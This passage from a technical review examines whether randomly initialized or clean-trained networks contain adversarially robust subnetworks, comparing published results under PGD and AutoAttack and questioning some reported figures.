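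The pattern of removal mattered more than any of these. A convolutional layer turns one stack of image-like grids of numbers, called channels, into another. For each pair of input and output channels, it has a kernel, usually a 3-by-3 grid of weights, which it slides across the input channel. The searches described so far could remove any single weight. Fu and colleagues also tried removing whole rows of a kernel, whole kernels and whole channels, since computers can exploit regular gaps more easily than scattered ones. Removing rows or kernels still gave robust subnetworks, though these fell further short of the trained network. Removing channels gave none with decent robustness.

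Fu and colleagues suggest that a large block of random weights is unlikely to be "lucky enough" to extract useful features. Arithmetic supports this for a layer with 256 input and 256 output channels whose weights differ only in sign. The layer has 65,536 kernels of nine weights each. Nine signs can form only 512 patterns, so each pattern occurs about 128 times, and a search that keeps or removes whole kernels can find almost any small pattern it needs. A search over whole channels has only 256 to choose from. Each channel contains 2,304 weights, which allow $2^{2304}$ sign patterns, so the chance that any of the 256 forms a useful detector is negligible. Fu and colleagues also suggest that an initialization designed for the purpose might help.

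### Training the surviving weights

The untrained subnetworks found by the search were often already nearly as robust as adversarial training could make them with the same connections. In subnetworks with between 1% and 20% of the weights, training those weights changed robust accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.5 points, and most subnetworks improved. If the search had found only a rough approximation to a robust network, the gains should have been much larger.

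Fu and colleagues then kept the mask, drew new random values for the surviving weights and trained those adversarially. When the mask kept between 5% and 20% of the weights, the trained subnetworks were no more robust than the original untrained ones, and some were less robust. The researchers mention one exception, the WideResNet-32 with 1% of its weights, where the trained subnetwork did better than the untrained one. They think even 1% of such a large network has enough capacity to learn from scratch.

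Fu and colleagues conclude that the subnetworks "win a better initialization", much as Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets do. The comparison favors the inherited weights, since training from them starts with a network that is already robust, while training from new values starts with one that presumably performs at chance. Even so, the result is some evidence about what a mask contains. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work on ordinary training reporting that the locations of the weights hold most of the information that training encodes. In a random network, however, a location is useful because of the value that happened to be drawn there. If the search keeps a connection because its weight is positive, a new draw makes that weight negative half the time.

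Experiments by Christopherson and colleagues on clean Fashion-MNIST images suggest that a mask can work well with a network's initial weights even if it wasn't chosen for them. They used several methods that train and prune a network together, then reset the remaining weights to their initial values. With 10% of the weights kept, a mask from repeated magnitude pruning gave 64% accuracy, and one from movement pruning, which removes weights that training moves towards zero, gave 76%. Edge-popup, which chooses its mask for the initial weights, reached 78%.

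The most robust subnetworks still come from networks whose weights were adversarially trained before the search. Fu and colleagues ran their search on a ResNet-18 that they had first trained adversarially on CIFAR-10. When the same fraction of weights was kept, its subnetworks were more robust than those from the randomly initialized ResNet-18, even after the random network's subnetworks had their remaining weights trained adversarially. They infer that the extra weights help during adversarial training, even if they are pruned afterwards. Their claim that adversarial training of the weights is "not indispensable" therefore holds for reaching comparable robustness, but not for reaching the highest.

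A random parent network has the advantage of not having been trained for a particular task. Fu and colleagues found robust subnetworks for both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos, in the same random ResNet-18. They also compared subnetworks from a random parent with ones from a ResNet-18 adversarially trained on a different dataset. On CIFAR-100, with 5% of the weights, the random parent's subnetwork was 1.7 points more robust than one from a parent adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, the difference was as large as 2.8 points. These differences are modest, but they go against the idea that adversarial training builds general-purpose robust parts that a search can reuse for any task.

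### Subnetworks with weights of +1 and −1

Liu and colleagues took the idea further by keeping only 1% of the weights, about 213,000 of 21 million, in a random ResNet-34 whose weights were all +1 or −1. They tested with AutoAttack, which is stricter than the 20-step PGD used in most of Fu and colleagues' experiments. The table below gives robust accuracies in per cent. ImageNet100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

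| | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | CIFAR-100, ε = 4/255 | ImageNet100, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network, adversarially trained | 43.3 | 36.6 | 53.9 |
| Full network, adversarially trained with binary weights | 40.3 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Adversarially trained, pruned to 1%, fine-tuned | 42.7 | 33.0 | 43.2 |
| Subnetwork of random ±1 network, 1% kept | 45.1 | 34.8 | 33.0 |

The third row is Sehwag and colleagues' complete method, which Liu and colleagues ran with their own division of the budget among layers. On CIFAR-10 the random network's subnetwork was the most robust of the four, 1.8 points ahead of a trained network with a hundred times as many weights. But its clean accuracy was lower, at 76.6% compared with 81.0% for the full network.

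The 1.8-point lead is not secure. The subnetwork was less robust than the adversarially trained full network by 1.9 points on a ResNet-18 and 0.5 points on a ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues give no error bars for the comparison, and they chose the share kept, the division among layers and the spread of the starting scores using accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, which slightly favors their method. The baseline could also have been stronger. They trained a full ResNet-34 with TRADES, a version of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and it reached 49.1%, four points above the subnetwork. The safer conclusion is that 1% of a random network can come within a few points of good adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

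Liu and colleagues also adversarially trained two narrow ResNet-34s with similar numbers of weights to the subnetwork, about 200,000 and 216,000, which reached 42.0% and 38.8%. TRADES raised the better result only to 42.6%. These networks are as deep as the random parent, so one objection to Fu and colleagues' ImageNet comparison does not apply here. The subnetwork still benefited from a search over 21 million scores.

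On ImageNet100 the subnetwork was 21 points less robust than the full network. The table suggests that this is largely because the subnetwork's weights are binary and it keeps only 1% of the random network's. Forcing the full network's weights to be binary during adversarial training lowered its robustness by about 20 points, and pruning an ordinary trained network to 1% of its weights lowered robustness by 11. Among trained networks with both restrictions, the best result was 18.2%, though Liu and colleagues had to add binary weights to pruning methods that others had designed without them. All these results come from training with a single-step attack, because multi-step PGD on large images would have taken too much computation.

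Searches without any attack help separate the difficulty of the task from that of robustness. In a search on clean images, the ±1 subnetwork with 1% of the weights reached 94.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.8% for the trained full network. On ImageNet100, the subnetwork reached 72.8% and the full network 80.3%. That gap of 7.5 points grew to 21 when both networks had to resist attacks. Robust classification seems to need more capacity than ordinary classification, as Mądry and colleagues had found for trained networks, and a tiny binary subnetwork reaches its capacity limit sooner.

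On CIFAR-10, surprisingly small subnetworks can still be somewhat robust. With 0.5% of the ResNet-34's weights, about 106,000, the best subnetwork had 41.0% robust accuracy. With 0.2%, about 43,000, the best had 35.0%. Robust accuracy also peaks at a smaller size than clean accuracy does. When every layer kept the same share of its weights, Liu and colleagues got their highest robust accuracy with 20% of the weights, while Ramanujan and colleagues got their highest clean accuracy with 50%. The number of possible masks is largest at 50%, so the robust search did best with fewer masks to choose from. Liu and colleagues connect the smaller size with an earlier finding that adversarial training tends to produce sparse kernels even without pruning.

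### Which connections survive

Liu and colleagues found that the connections kept by the masks cluster. In a convolutional layer with 256 input and 256 output channels, where the mask kept 1% of the weights, about 40% of the channels had lost every connection. A random mask would keep an average of 23 of each channel's 2,304 weights, and the probability that it would remove all of a given channel's weights is about one in ten billion. In 500 simulations of random pruning, the surviving connections were spread far more evenly over the channels.

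The same holds within individual kernels. By their estimate, random pruning at this rate would leave about eight of the layer's 65,536 kernels with three surviving weights and probably none with four. In the masks found by the search, many kernels keep more than three weights and a few keep all nine.

Where the search had removed all the connections of an output channel in one layer, it had usually also removed the matching input channel in the next layer of the same block. In effect, it had removed entire units, although it selected weights individually.

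Edge-popup's update rule offers a likely explanation. Each score changes in proportion to the signal its connection carries and to the gradient at the unit it feeds. A channel with no incoming connections outputs zero, so the scores of its outgoing connections stop receiving updates. A channel with no outgoing connections has zero gradient, so the scores of its incoming connections stop receiving updates too. Liu and colleagues also used weight decay, which shrinks every score a little at each step, so scores without updates gradually fall in the ranking. A channel with no connections on one side therefore tends to lose those on the other, and once it has none on either side, it stays disconnected.

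Liu and colleagues found the same alignment in searches on clean images, so it seems to be a product of mask search in general rather than specific to robust networks. It is also consistent with Fu and colleagues' failure to find robust subnetworks by removing whole channels. In that experiment, every remaining channel had to keep all of its random weights, whereas the remaining channels in Liu and colleagues' masks are very sparse, and the search chose their few connections one by one.

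### Graph networks and transformers

Most later work on untrained subnetworks concerns clean accuracy, but some of it tests robustness outside image classification. *You Can Have Better Graph Neural Networks by Not Training Weights* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, or whole graphs, such as molecules. These networks are much smaller than image classifiers, so it was unclear whether a random one would have enough spare weights to contain a good subnetwork. Edge-popup matched the trained networks only when it kept about half the weights. Huang and colleagues did better by starting with all the weights, gradually pruning more of them, and ranking scores across layers. Their method found subnetworks that matched trained networks while keeping as little as 1% of the weights.

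They also report that the subnetworks withstand perturbed inputs well. Their search minimizes an ordinary loss without using attacks, so this robustness would be a by-product, unlike in Fu and colleagues' or Liu and colleagues' experiments. Part of the apparent advantage may come from comparing the subnetworks with poorly trained networks. Deep graph networks are hard to train because repeated averaging over neighboring nodes makes all nodes look alike. On the Cora citation dataset, a trained 32-layer network reached 21.2% clean accuracy, while an untrained subnetwork reached 77.5%. The best of six established remedies for the averaging problem raised the trained network's accuracy to 75.5%. A robustness comparison can show a benefit from leaving the weights untrained only if the trained networks in it are trained equally well.

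For transformers, the architecture behind current language models, theory is ahead of robustness testing. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) proves that randomly initialized attention mechanisms, the central component of transformers, contain strong lottery tickets. The theorem covers how closely a subnetwork can approximate a given attention mechanism, but not whether it withstands attacks.

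*Uncovering Strong Lottery Tickets in Graph Transformers* (Ito, Yan and colleagues, 2025) searched experimentally for such subnetworks in three transformers for graph data. The standard search worked poorly because features in these networks differ greatly in scale and fixed random weights cannot adjust to that, so attention became heavily biased and performance unstable. With a correction called Adaptive Scaling, Ito and colleagues found subnetworks that were about as accurate as trained networks and used 2 to 32 times less memory. They also report greater robustness to adversarial perturbations, but attacks on a graph differ from small changes to pixel values, so this result does not apply directly to transformers that classify images.

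## What has been found inside networks trained only on clean images?

Two teams have searched networks trained only on clean images for robust subnetworks without changing any weights, and both found some. Only the second team also searched randomly initialized networks for comparison, and these gave more robust subnetworks than the standardly trained ones.

### Nine subnetworks of a VGG-16

Most of Sehwag and colleagues' paper is about compressing networks that are already robust. Near the end they report a short experiment of a different kind. They trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: on clean images, adversarially, and for randomized smoothing, a technique that gives provable robustness. They then searched each parent three times, once for each of the same three goals. Every search kept half the weights, and no fine-tuning followed. To measure robust accuracy, they ran 50-step PGD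 from ten starting points per image, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Parent's training | Parent itself | Subnetwork searched for clean accuracy | Subnetwork searched for robust accuracy | Subnetwork searched for certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 clean, 0 robust | 95.0 | 43.5 | 53.0 |
| Adversarial | 82.7 clean, 51.9 robust | 94.1 | 51.4 | 63.6 |
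| Randomized smoothing | 82.1 clean, 61.1 certified | 93.7 | 48.8 | 60.7 |

The same search found a subnetwork with 43.5% robust accuracy in the standardly trained parent and one with 51.4% in the adversarially trained parent, so adversarial training of the weights added 7.9 points. A longer search might have narrowed the gap, since this one was much shorter than the parents' training.

The opposite search looked for a subnetwork with high clean accuracy inside an adversarially trained network. The full network classified 82.7% of clean images correctly, while a subnetwork made of half its weights, with their values unchanged, classified 94.1% correctly. Selecting half the weights of a VGG-16 can evidently change its robustness or its clean accuracy a great deal.

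The last column needs some explanation. Randomized smoothing replaces a network's single prediction with a vote. It adds random noise to an image many times, has the network classify each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network chooses the winning class with probability at least $p$. Then no perturbation shorter than

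$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the outcome of the vote, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Length here is the square root of the summed squared changes to the pixel values. Changing all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image by 2/255 gives a length of about 111/255, and Sehwag and colleagues required $R$ to be at least 110/255 as a stand-in for that limit. With their $\sigma$ of 0.25, the correct class has to win about 96% of the noisy copies. It did so on 53.0% of the test images.

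The 53.0% was computed without an attack, so a weak attack can't have inflated it. It therefore complements the 43.5%, which is only an upper bound. But the perturbation limit is a quarter of the one in the PGD test, and the guarantee applies to the vote over 10,000 noisy copies, not to a single prediction by the subnetwork. Sehwag and colleagues also give no certified accuracy for the standardly trained parent, so we can't tell how much of the 53.0% came from the mask and how much from the voting.

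Unexpectedly, the best certified result came from a subnetwork of the adversarially trained VGG-16, which reached 63.6%, compared with 61.1% for the full network trained for smoothing. The subnetwork also did better on SVHN, with 61.3% against 60.1%.

### Missing controls

The nine results come from nine different masks, so the 95.0% clean accuracy in the first row and the 43.5% robust accuracy belong to different subnetworks. Sehwag and colleagues do not give the clean accuracy of the robust one. As a rough guide, compressed VGG-16 networks in their other experiments with 41% to 46% robust accuracy had between 71% and 77% clean accuracy, although these had undergone adversarial fine-tuning. If the robust subnetwork was similar, it lost about 20 points of its parent's clean accuracy, which would be a large loss from removing some fragile connections.

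Sehwag and colleagues did not run the same search on a random VGG-16, which would have shown what the parent's clean training contributed. They also do not report the robust accuracy of a mask chosen without attacks, such as a random mask or the magnitude-pruning mask from which the search starts. That accuracy was presumably close to zero, but reporting it would have shown how much the search added. They tried only one architecture and one share of weights kept in this experiment, and they give no error bars. They ran AutoAttack only on subnetworks of adversarially trained parents.

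The paper's appendices cover the amount of search data, the number of epochs and quantization, among other things, but none of these controls. The reviewers did not ask for them either. In the public reviews of Sehwag and colleagues' paper, one reviewer thought the finding deserved further exploration in independent work. Another found its mention in the abstract "a bit out of blue", asked why it was relevant, and said it would be useful to find such subnetworks without training. Fu and colleagues did that a year later. Pavlitska and colleagues' 2023 review of the literature on compression and robustness describes the compression method but does not mention the hidden subnetworks.

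### Three parents under the same search

Fu and colleagues added the missing comparison with randomly initialized networks. They applied their search to random, standardly trained and adversarially trained versions of a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and tested the subnetworks against 20-step PGD attacks. When the subnetworks kept the same share of weights, those from standardly trained networks were the least robust, those from random networks were more robust, and those from adversarially trained networks were the most robust.

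Standardly trained parents with almost no robust accuracy contained decently robust subnetworks, which supports Sehwag and colleagues' finding in two more architectures. But these subnetworks were less robust than those found in untrained parents. When Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison in the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with perturbation limits of 12/255 and 16/255, the order stayed the same and the gap between random and standardly trained parents widened.

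They present these results only in graphs, so the gaps are hard to state exactly. Their account of clean accuracy is also inconsistent. In the main text, they say that subnetworks from random parents are also more accurate on clean images than those from standardly trained parents. In the appendix, which contains the clean-accuracy graphs, they call the two comparable.

The random parents may have had an advantage unrelated to training. Fu and colleagues initialized them with the Signed Kaiming Constant, the best of the four initializations they tried. Training, by contrast, leaves many weights close to zero, and masking those weights has little effect. They did not repeat the comparison with the other three initializations, so a random parent with normally distributed weights might have done no better than a standardly trained one. Another useful control would be to shuffle a trained parent's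 weights within each layer, which would preserve their sizes but destroy what the parent had learned.

The starting scores might matter too. Random starting scores had worked badly in Sehwag and colleagues' trained parent networks, and Fu and colleagues do not specify which scores they used. But poor starting scores can't be the whole explanation, because the adversarially trained parents would have had the same disadvantage and still performed best.

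### Noise as an explanation

Fu and colleagues suggest that standardly trained parents do worse because their features are unusually sensitive to changes in the input. They gave all three versions of the ResNet-18 clean images and the same images with random noise of magnitude $\varepsilon$, then measured the normalized distance between the two outputs of the last convolutional layer. The distance was large in the standardly trained network and small in the adversarially trained one. They argue that a search that starts with sensitive features is likely to end with a less robust subnetwork.

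However, random noise is a poor substitute for an attack, because a network can be almost unaffected by noise and still fail under attack. In the earlier example of a weighted sum of 3,072 pixel values, an attack within 8/255 lowered the sum by 0.96. If each value moves up or down at random by the same amount, most of the changes cancel and the sum typically moves by about 0.017. The attack therefore moves the sum about 55 times as far (a factor of $\sqrt{3072}$).

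Also, the measurement was made on the full parents, while the subnetworks whose robustness needs explaining lack many of the parents' connections. Nor is a small distance necessarily a good sign, because a network that gave nearly the same output for every image would be insensitive to noise but useless for classification.

Sehwag and colleagues' table gives the idea some indirect support. The parent trained for randomized smoothing, which teaches a network to classify noisy images, yielded a subnetwork with 48.8% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 43.5% for the subnetwork from the standardly trained parent. But such training usually also makes the parent somewhat resistant to attacks, so the improvement may not come from the parent's resistance to noise.

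### Adjusting whole channels

These two experiments, from 2020 and 2021, appear to be the only direct tests, meaning that they start with a network trained only on clean images, use adversarial examples to search for a mask, and leave the weights unchanged. Together they cover three architectures and two datasets of small images. Later studies changed some of the weights or looked for a different kind of robustness.

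The closest is by Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022), in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*. They took a ResNet-20 trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and froze everything except its batch normalization layers, which in this network have a trainable scale and shift for every channel. These make up 0.15% of the parameters. Walter and colleagues trained them adversarially, then did the same in a network whose other weights were random. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images, at a limit of 8/255. Converted from error rates to accuracies in per cent, the results were:

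| | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 95.9 | 0.2 |
| Standard training, then adversarial training of scales and shifts | 70.3 | 29.5 |
| Random weights, adversarial training of scales and shifts | 56.7 | 2.0 |
| Adversarial training of all parameters | 82.3 | 41.6 |

Here the standardly trained parent network did far better than the random one, whereas Fu and colleagues found the opposite order. Walter and colleagues conclude that random features are no use for building robust classifiers. That is too broad, because mask searches have found robust subnetworks in random networks.

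The results probably differ because the methods select units of different sizes. A scale close to zero switches off a whole channel, so tuning the scales resembles a mask search over whole channels, which had also failed in Fu and colleagues' randomly initialized parent networks. A search over single connections can build new detectors out of random weights. Adjusting whole channels works only if some of them already detect something useful, and such channels seem to exist after clean training but not after random initialization.

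The scales and shifts can do more than a mask, since they can also strengthen a channel, reverse its sign or move its output up or down. Walter and colleagues looked for signs that the network was mainly switching channels off. A batch normalization layer multiplies each channel by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}$, where $\gamma$ is the trained scale, $\sigma^2$ the channel's variance and $\epsilon$ a small constant that prevents division by zero. Adversarially training these layers lowered the average multiplier by 0.177. They interpret this as some of the fragile features being turned off, though turning many channels down slightly would also lower the average.

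Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, also left most of a trained network unchanged. They started with image classifiers trained on ImageNet and used a short period of adversarial training to find the roughly 5% of parameters with the largest gradients. They then adversarially trained only those parameters. In ViT-B, a transformer for images, this gave higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than adversarially training all the parameters. The result shows that changing a few weights can make an ordinary network robust. It doesn't show that the network contains a robust subnetwork, because the method selects weights to change, whereas a subnetwork search selects weights to keep.

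### Masks in language models

Zheng, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the idea to BERT, a language model that is pretrained on a large collection of text and then fine-tuned on labelled examples of a particular task. They first fine-tuned BERT normally, then froze its weights and learned a mask with an adversarial loss. Because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, they perturbed the vectors that represent words inside the model while learning the mask. Finally, they reset the weights the mask kept to their pretrained values and fine-tuned them again without attacks.

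The last step means that this is not a fixed-weight test, but it is still informative because information about attacks could reach the final network only through the mask. The table below gives accuracy in per cent under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms until the prediction changes. IMDB and SST-2 contain film reviews, and AG News contains news articles.

| | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
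|---|---|---|---|
| Full BERT, ordinary fine-tuning | 12.2 | 14.9 | 5.0 |
| Full BERT, adversarial training (FreeLB) | 27.2 | 24.3 | 14.4 |
| Random mask | 7.4 | 6.3 | 2.4 |
| Mask learned without attacks | 5.4 | 8.8 | 3.5 |
| Mask learned with attacks | 55.6 | 28.5 | 26.7 |

Zheng and colleagues tested a random mask, which the image experiments did not, and found it less robust than the full model. A mask learned without attacks did not improve robustness either. The masks learned with attacks kept 60% to 80% of the weights and lowered clean accuracy by at most 1.1 points. Zheng and colleagues tried a range of sizes and reported the most robust, so the results are somewhat inflated, but choosing among sizes is unlikely to explain a gain of 43 points on IMDB.

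The mask also depended on the pretrained weights. When Zheng and colleagues gave the surviving weights new random values before the final fine-tuning, accuracy under attack fell to between 0.2% and 2.1%. They also tried keeping all of BERT's connections and giving random values only to the weights that the mask would have removed. After ordinary fine-tuning, this network's accuracy under attack was 13.4% on IMDB, 21.8% on AG News and 15.7% on SST-2, all higher than ordinary BERT's. They conclude that some pretrained weights contribute nothing to accuracy and may harm robustness.

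Liu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *A Win-win Deal*, did keep BERT's weights fixed, but studied robustness to misleading patterns in the training data. In one task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In the training examples, sentences that share many words usually do follow from each other, so BERT learns to rely on shared words and does badly on HANS, a test set in which this shortcut fails. A mask search that gave less weight to examples solvable by the shortcut found subnetworks of the fine-tuned BERT that relied on it less. When the search also used training examples without the shortcut, subnetworks with 30% to 80% of the weights reached nearly 100% accuracy on HANS and stayed close to the full model's accuracy on ordinary examples.

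Liu, Meng and colleagues also searched a pretrained BERT that had not been trained on the task. It contained subnetworks that did well, but those in the fine-tuned BERT were better overall. Learning the task from biased examples therefore helped the later search for an unbiased subnetwork, whereas in Fu and colleagues' experiment learning from clean images hindered the search for a robust one. The two results are only loosely comparable, because Liu, Meng and colleagues started from a pretrained model rather than a random one and studied shortcuts in the data rather than attacks.

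In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues (2026) pursue a similar aim with ordinarily trained image classifiers. Their method freezes the weights and learns which whole neurons or filters to remove, using only the biased training set. One part of the loss gives more weight to the rare images that contradict the spurious pattern, and another penalizes information about that pattern in the network's features. They report that the resulting subnetworks are competitive with the best existing methods without fine-tuning. As in Walter and colleagues' experiment, selecting whole units was enough when the parent network had already learned to classify. The loss includes no adversarial perturbations, but adding them could test whether a standardly trained network also contains a robust subnetwork made of whole filters.

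## Do the results survive stronger attacks and independent re-runs?

Fu and colleagues measured most of their results with 20-step PGD, so those robust accuracies may be too high. They also tested some of their subnetworks with AutoAttack, a stronger attack. Two other teams have since repeated the search and tested the resulting subnetworks with AutoAttack. Liu and colleagues did so to get a baseline for their own method, and Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) did so for *Adversarial Pruning*, a benchmark of pruning methods. The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for subnetworks of a random ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

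| | 10% of weights kept | 5% kept | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 45.30 | 45.75 | – |
| Liu and colleagues' re-run | – | – | 31.98 |
| Piras and colleagues' re-run | 14.31 | 16.76 | 15.16 |

Liu and colleagues' figure is weaker evidence against Fu and colleagues' result than it looks, because Fu and colleagues published no AutoAttack result for subnetworks this small, and small subnetworks are less robust. In Liu and colleagues' searches of a random ResNet-34, which kept the same share of weights in every layer, reducing that share from 10% to 1% lowered robust accuracy by 7.6 points. If the drop is similar here, their re-run would have reached about 40% with 10% of the weights kept, some 6 points below the original. They also got 5 points less than Fu and colleagues when they adversarially trained the full ResNet-18 (41.50% against 46.39%), so much of the shortfall may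 come from general differences in training.

At 1%, though, the original method falls well short of adversarial training. In Liu and colleagues' re-runs, it reached 34.95% robust accuracy in a ResNet-34 and 35.40% in a ResNet-50, about 8 points below the full networks. On ImageNet100, the ResNet-34 subnetwork reached 17.54%, compared with 53.92% for the full network.

### The benchmark's low figures

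The benchmark results are harder to reconcile with the others. Both re-runs used public code and kept 1% of a ResNet-18, yet one subnetwork was twice as robust as the other. Both teams tested with AutoAttack, so the difference probably comes from the searches rather than the attack.

Piras and colleagues' other results support this. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, in per cent:

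| | 10% of weights kept | 5% kept | 1% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 60.9 / 14.3 | 56.9 / 16.8 | 48.9 / 15.2 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 75.8 / 27.0 | 71.5 / 23.9 | 64.2 / 14.8 |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 79.9 / 34.2 | 74.9 / 31.9 | 61.6 / 25.4 |
| VGG-16, SVHN | 88.7 / 44.0 | 87.6 / 41.9 | 88.4 / 41.3 |

The ResNet-18 subnetworks classified CIFAR-10 poorly even without an attack. Fu and colleagues' subnetwork with 20% of the weights had about 79% clean accuracy, and AutoAttack left 54% of its correct classifications unchanged. At that proportion, the benchmark's 10% subnetwork would have had about 33% robust accuracy, but it had 14.3%. The search therefore found a subnetwork that was both inaccurate and unusually fragile.

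On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 subnetwork with 10% of the weights had about the same clean accuracy as several rival methods that train the weights, but its robust accuracy was only 27.0%, while most of those rivals had around 40%. Searching with too weak an attack could produce this pattern. Liu and colleagues saw a milder version when they searched with a single-step attack, which raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy.

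The same method did well on SVHN. The VGG-16 subnetwork with 10% of the weights came sixth of the ten methods that remove individual weights, 0.01 points behind the fifth. Its robust accuracy of 44.0% was within 2 points of every full VGG-16 that Piras and colleagues trained adversarially on SVHN. With 1% of the weights, it was slightly more robust than Sehwag and colleagues' complete method, which fine-tunes the weights. The competition was weaker than on CIFAR-10 because several of the other methods had trouble fitting SVHN at all. Piras and colleagues also draw their conclusions mainly from CIFAR-10. Still, this is an independent case of an untrained subnetwork nearly matching adversarial training.

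Piras and colleagues acknowledge trouble reproducing Fu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results and invite the original team to send its saved networks. They report a discrepancy of about 15 percentage points but don't specify which measure they used. They may have meant accuracy on clean images, because the gap under AutoAttack is 31 points when 10% of the weights are kept. On clean images, Fu and colleagues' subnetworks with 3% to 10% of the weights averaged 75.3%, about 14 points above the benchmark's 10% subnetwork.

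Piras and colleagues also list the method as never tested with AutoAttack, but Fu and colleagues' appendix gives AutoAttack results for six sizes of subnetwork in each of two architectures. Piras and colleagues therefore seem to have overlooked the figures most relevant for comparison with their own. Their results are good evidence that the search is easy to get wrong, but weaker evidence that the original subnetworks were fragile.

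### Robustness that hardly falls

The original figures have a problem of their own. These are Fu and colleagues' AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10 at two perturbation limits, in per cent:

| | ResNet-18, 8/255 | ResNet-18, 12/255 | WideResNet-32, 8/255 | WideResNet-32, 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of weights kept | 45.75 | 41.43 | 48.90 | 44.76 |
| 10% kept | 45.30 | 40.84 | 43.91 | 43.67 |
| 20% kept | 42.55 | 37.97 | 46.80 | 43.75 |
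| 30% kept | 45.14 | 39.94 | 48.91 | 44.53 |
| 50% kept | 42.19 | 37.75 | 48.28 | 42.35 |
| 70% kept | 42.18 | 37.80 | 44.46 | 39.04 |
| Full network, adversarially trained | 46.39 | 41.13 | 49.66 | 44.97 |

Raising the limit on how much an attacker can change each pixel by half should do considerable damage, but here it reduced the full ResNet-18's accuracy under attack by only 5.3 points. In *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022), a ResNet-18 trained for a limit of 8/255 lost 15 points over the same interval, falling from 48.84% to 33.69%. That network was trained with an extra penalty intended to help against unfamiliar attacks, so it should lose less than an ordinary adversarially trained network.

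Fu and colleagues may have trained separate networks for the larger limit, but 41% would still look unusually high. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports AutoAttack results for WideResNet-28-10, a larger network, apparently trained anew for each limit with single-step attacks. The best of these networks reached 32.13% at 12/255.

The table's entry for the WideResNet-32 subnetwork with 10% of the weights is especially odd. Its accuracy fell by only 0.24 points between the two limits, or 24 of the 10,000 test images. At 8/255 its accuracy is also well below that of the subnetworks with 5% and 20%, so the 43.91 may be a misprint.

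The results for $L_2$ attacks, which limit the length of the whole perturbation instead of the largest single change, are even stranger. PGD with a limit of 2 left the full ResNet-18 with 39.04% robust accuracy. AutoAttack left the ResNet-18 in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* with 24.38%, even though the limit was only 1. Using AutoAttack instead of PGD doesn't explain this, because AutoAttack's automatic version of PGD had already reduced that network's accuracy to 30.56%. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), the strongest attacks with a limit of 1.25 left another CIFAR-10 network, trained against attacks that limit the largest change, with about 11%.

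Fu and colleagues' own numbers allow a further check. Changing all 3,072 colour values of an image by 8/255 gives a perturbation of length

$$\frac{8}{255}\sqrt{3072} \approx 1.74.$$

An $L_2$ limit of 2 therefore permits every perturbation that the 8/255 limit permits, and many others that concentrate the change on a few pixels. The $L_2$ attack should lower accuracy much more, but the ResNet-18 subnetwork with 20% of the weights still had 42.51% accuracy under it, practically the same as the 42.55% under AutoAttack at 8/255. The most likely explanation is that the $L_2$ attack missed many adversarial examples.

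This undermines one of Fu and colleagues' claims. They found that the subnetworks were more robust than the adversarially trained full networks under large $L_2$ attacks, by as much as 11 points in the WideResNet-32, and inferred that the subnetworks are less overfitted to one kind of attack. Because both accuracies were badly overestimated, the difference between them is weak evidence for that inference.

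The results at 8/255 look more reliable. The full ResNet-18's 46.39% is ordinary. Piras and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18s ranged from 43.50% to 49.48%, and a fast training method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reached 50.45%. The full networks show the same implausibly slow decline as the subnetworks, so the problem probably lies in how Fu and colleagues tested larger perturbations and has little to do with the masks.

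### How high 45% is

All these networks are much less robust than the best available. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 73.71%, from a very large WideResNet trained adversarially with 300 million extra synthetic images. That network's clean accuracy is 93.68%. The best network the size of a ResNet-18 has a robust accuracy of 58.50% and was trained with 100 million synthetic images.

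Even AutoAttack can overestimate robustness. A version of the leading WideResNet has a higher AutoAttack score than the original, and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, at 75.28%. This version adds MeanSparse, an operation that filters small variations out of the network's features. An attack that approximates the gradient of this operation reduces the score to 73.10%, so RobustBench ranks the model second.

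### Signs of gradient masking

*Gradient masking* occurs when a network's gradients fail to lead an attacker to adversarial examples that exist, so the network seems robust under PGD when it isn't. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) reports that researchers who found ways around masked gradients broke most of the defences of their time. A later group broke thirteen more from leading conferences, although most of the developers had already tested their defences with attacks designed for them.

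A mask search could produce gradient masking by accident. It selects masks that give a low loss on the images PGD finds, and a mask can do this either by making the network robust or by preventing PGD from finding effective adversarial images.

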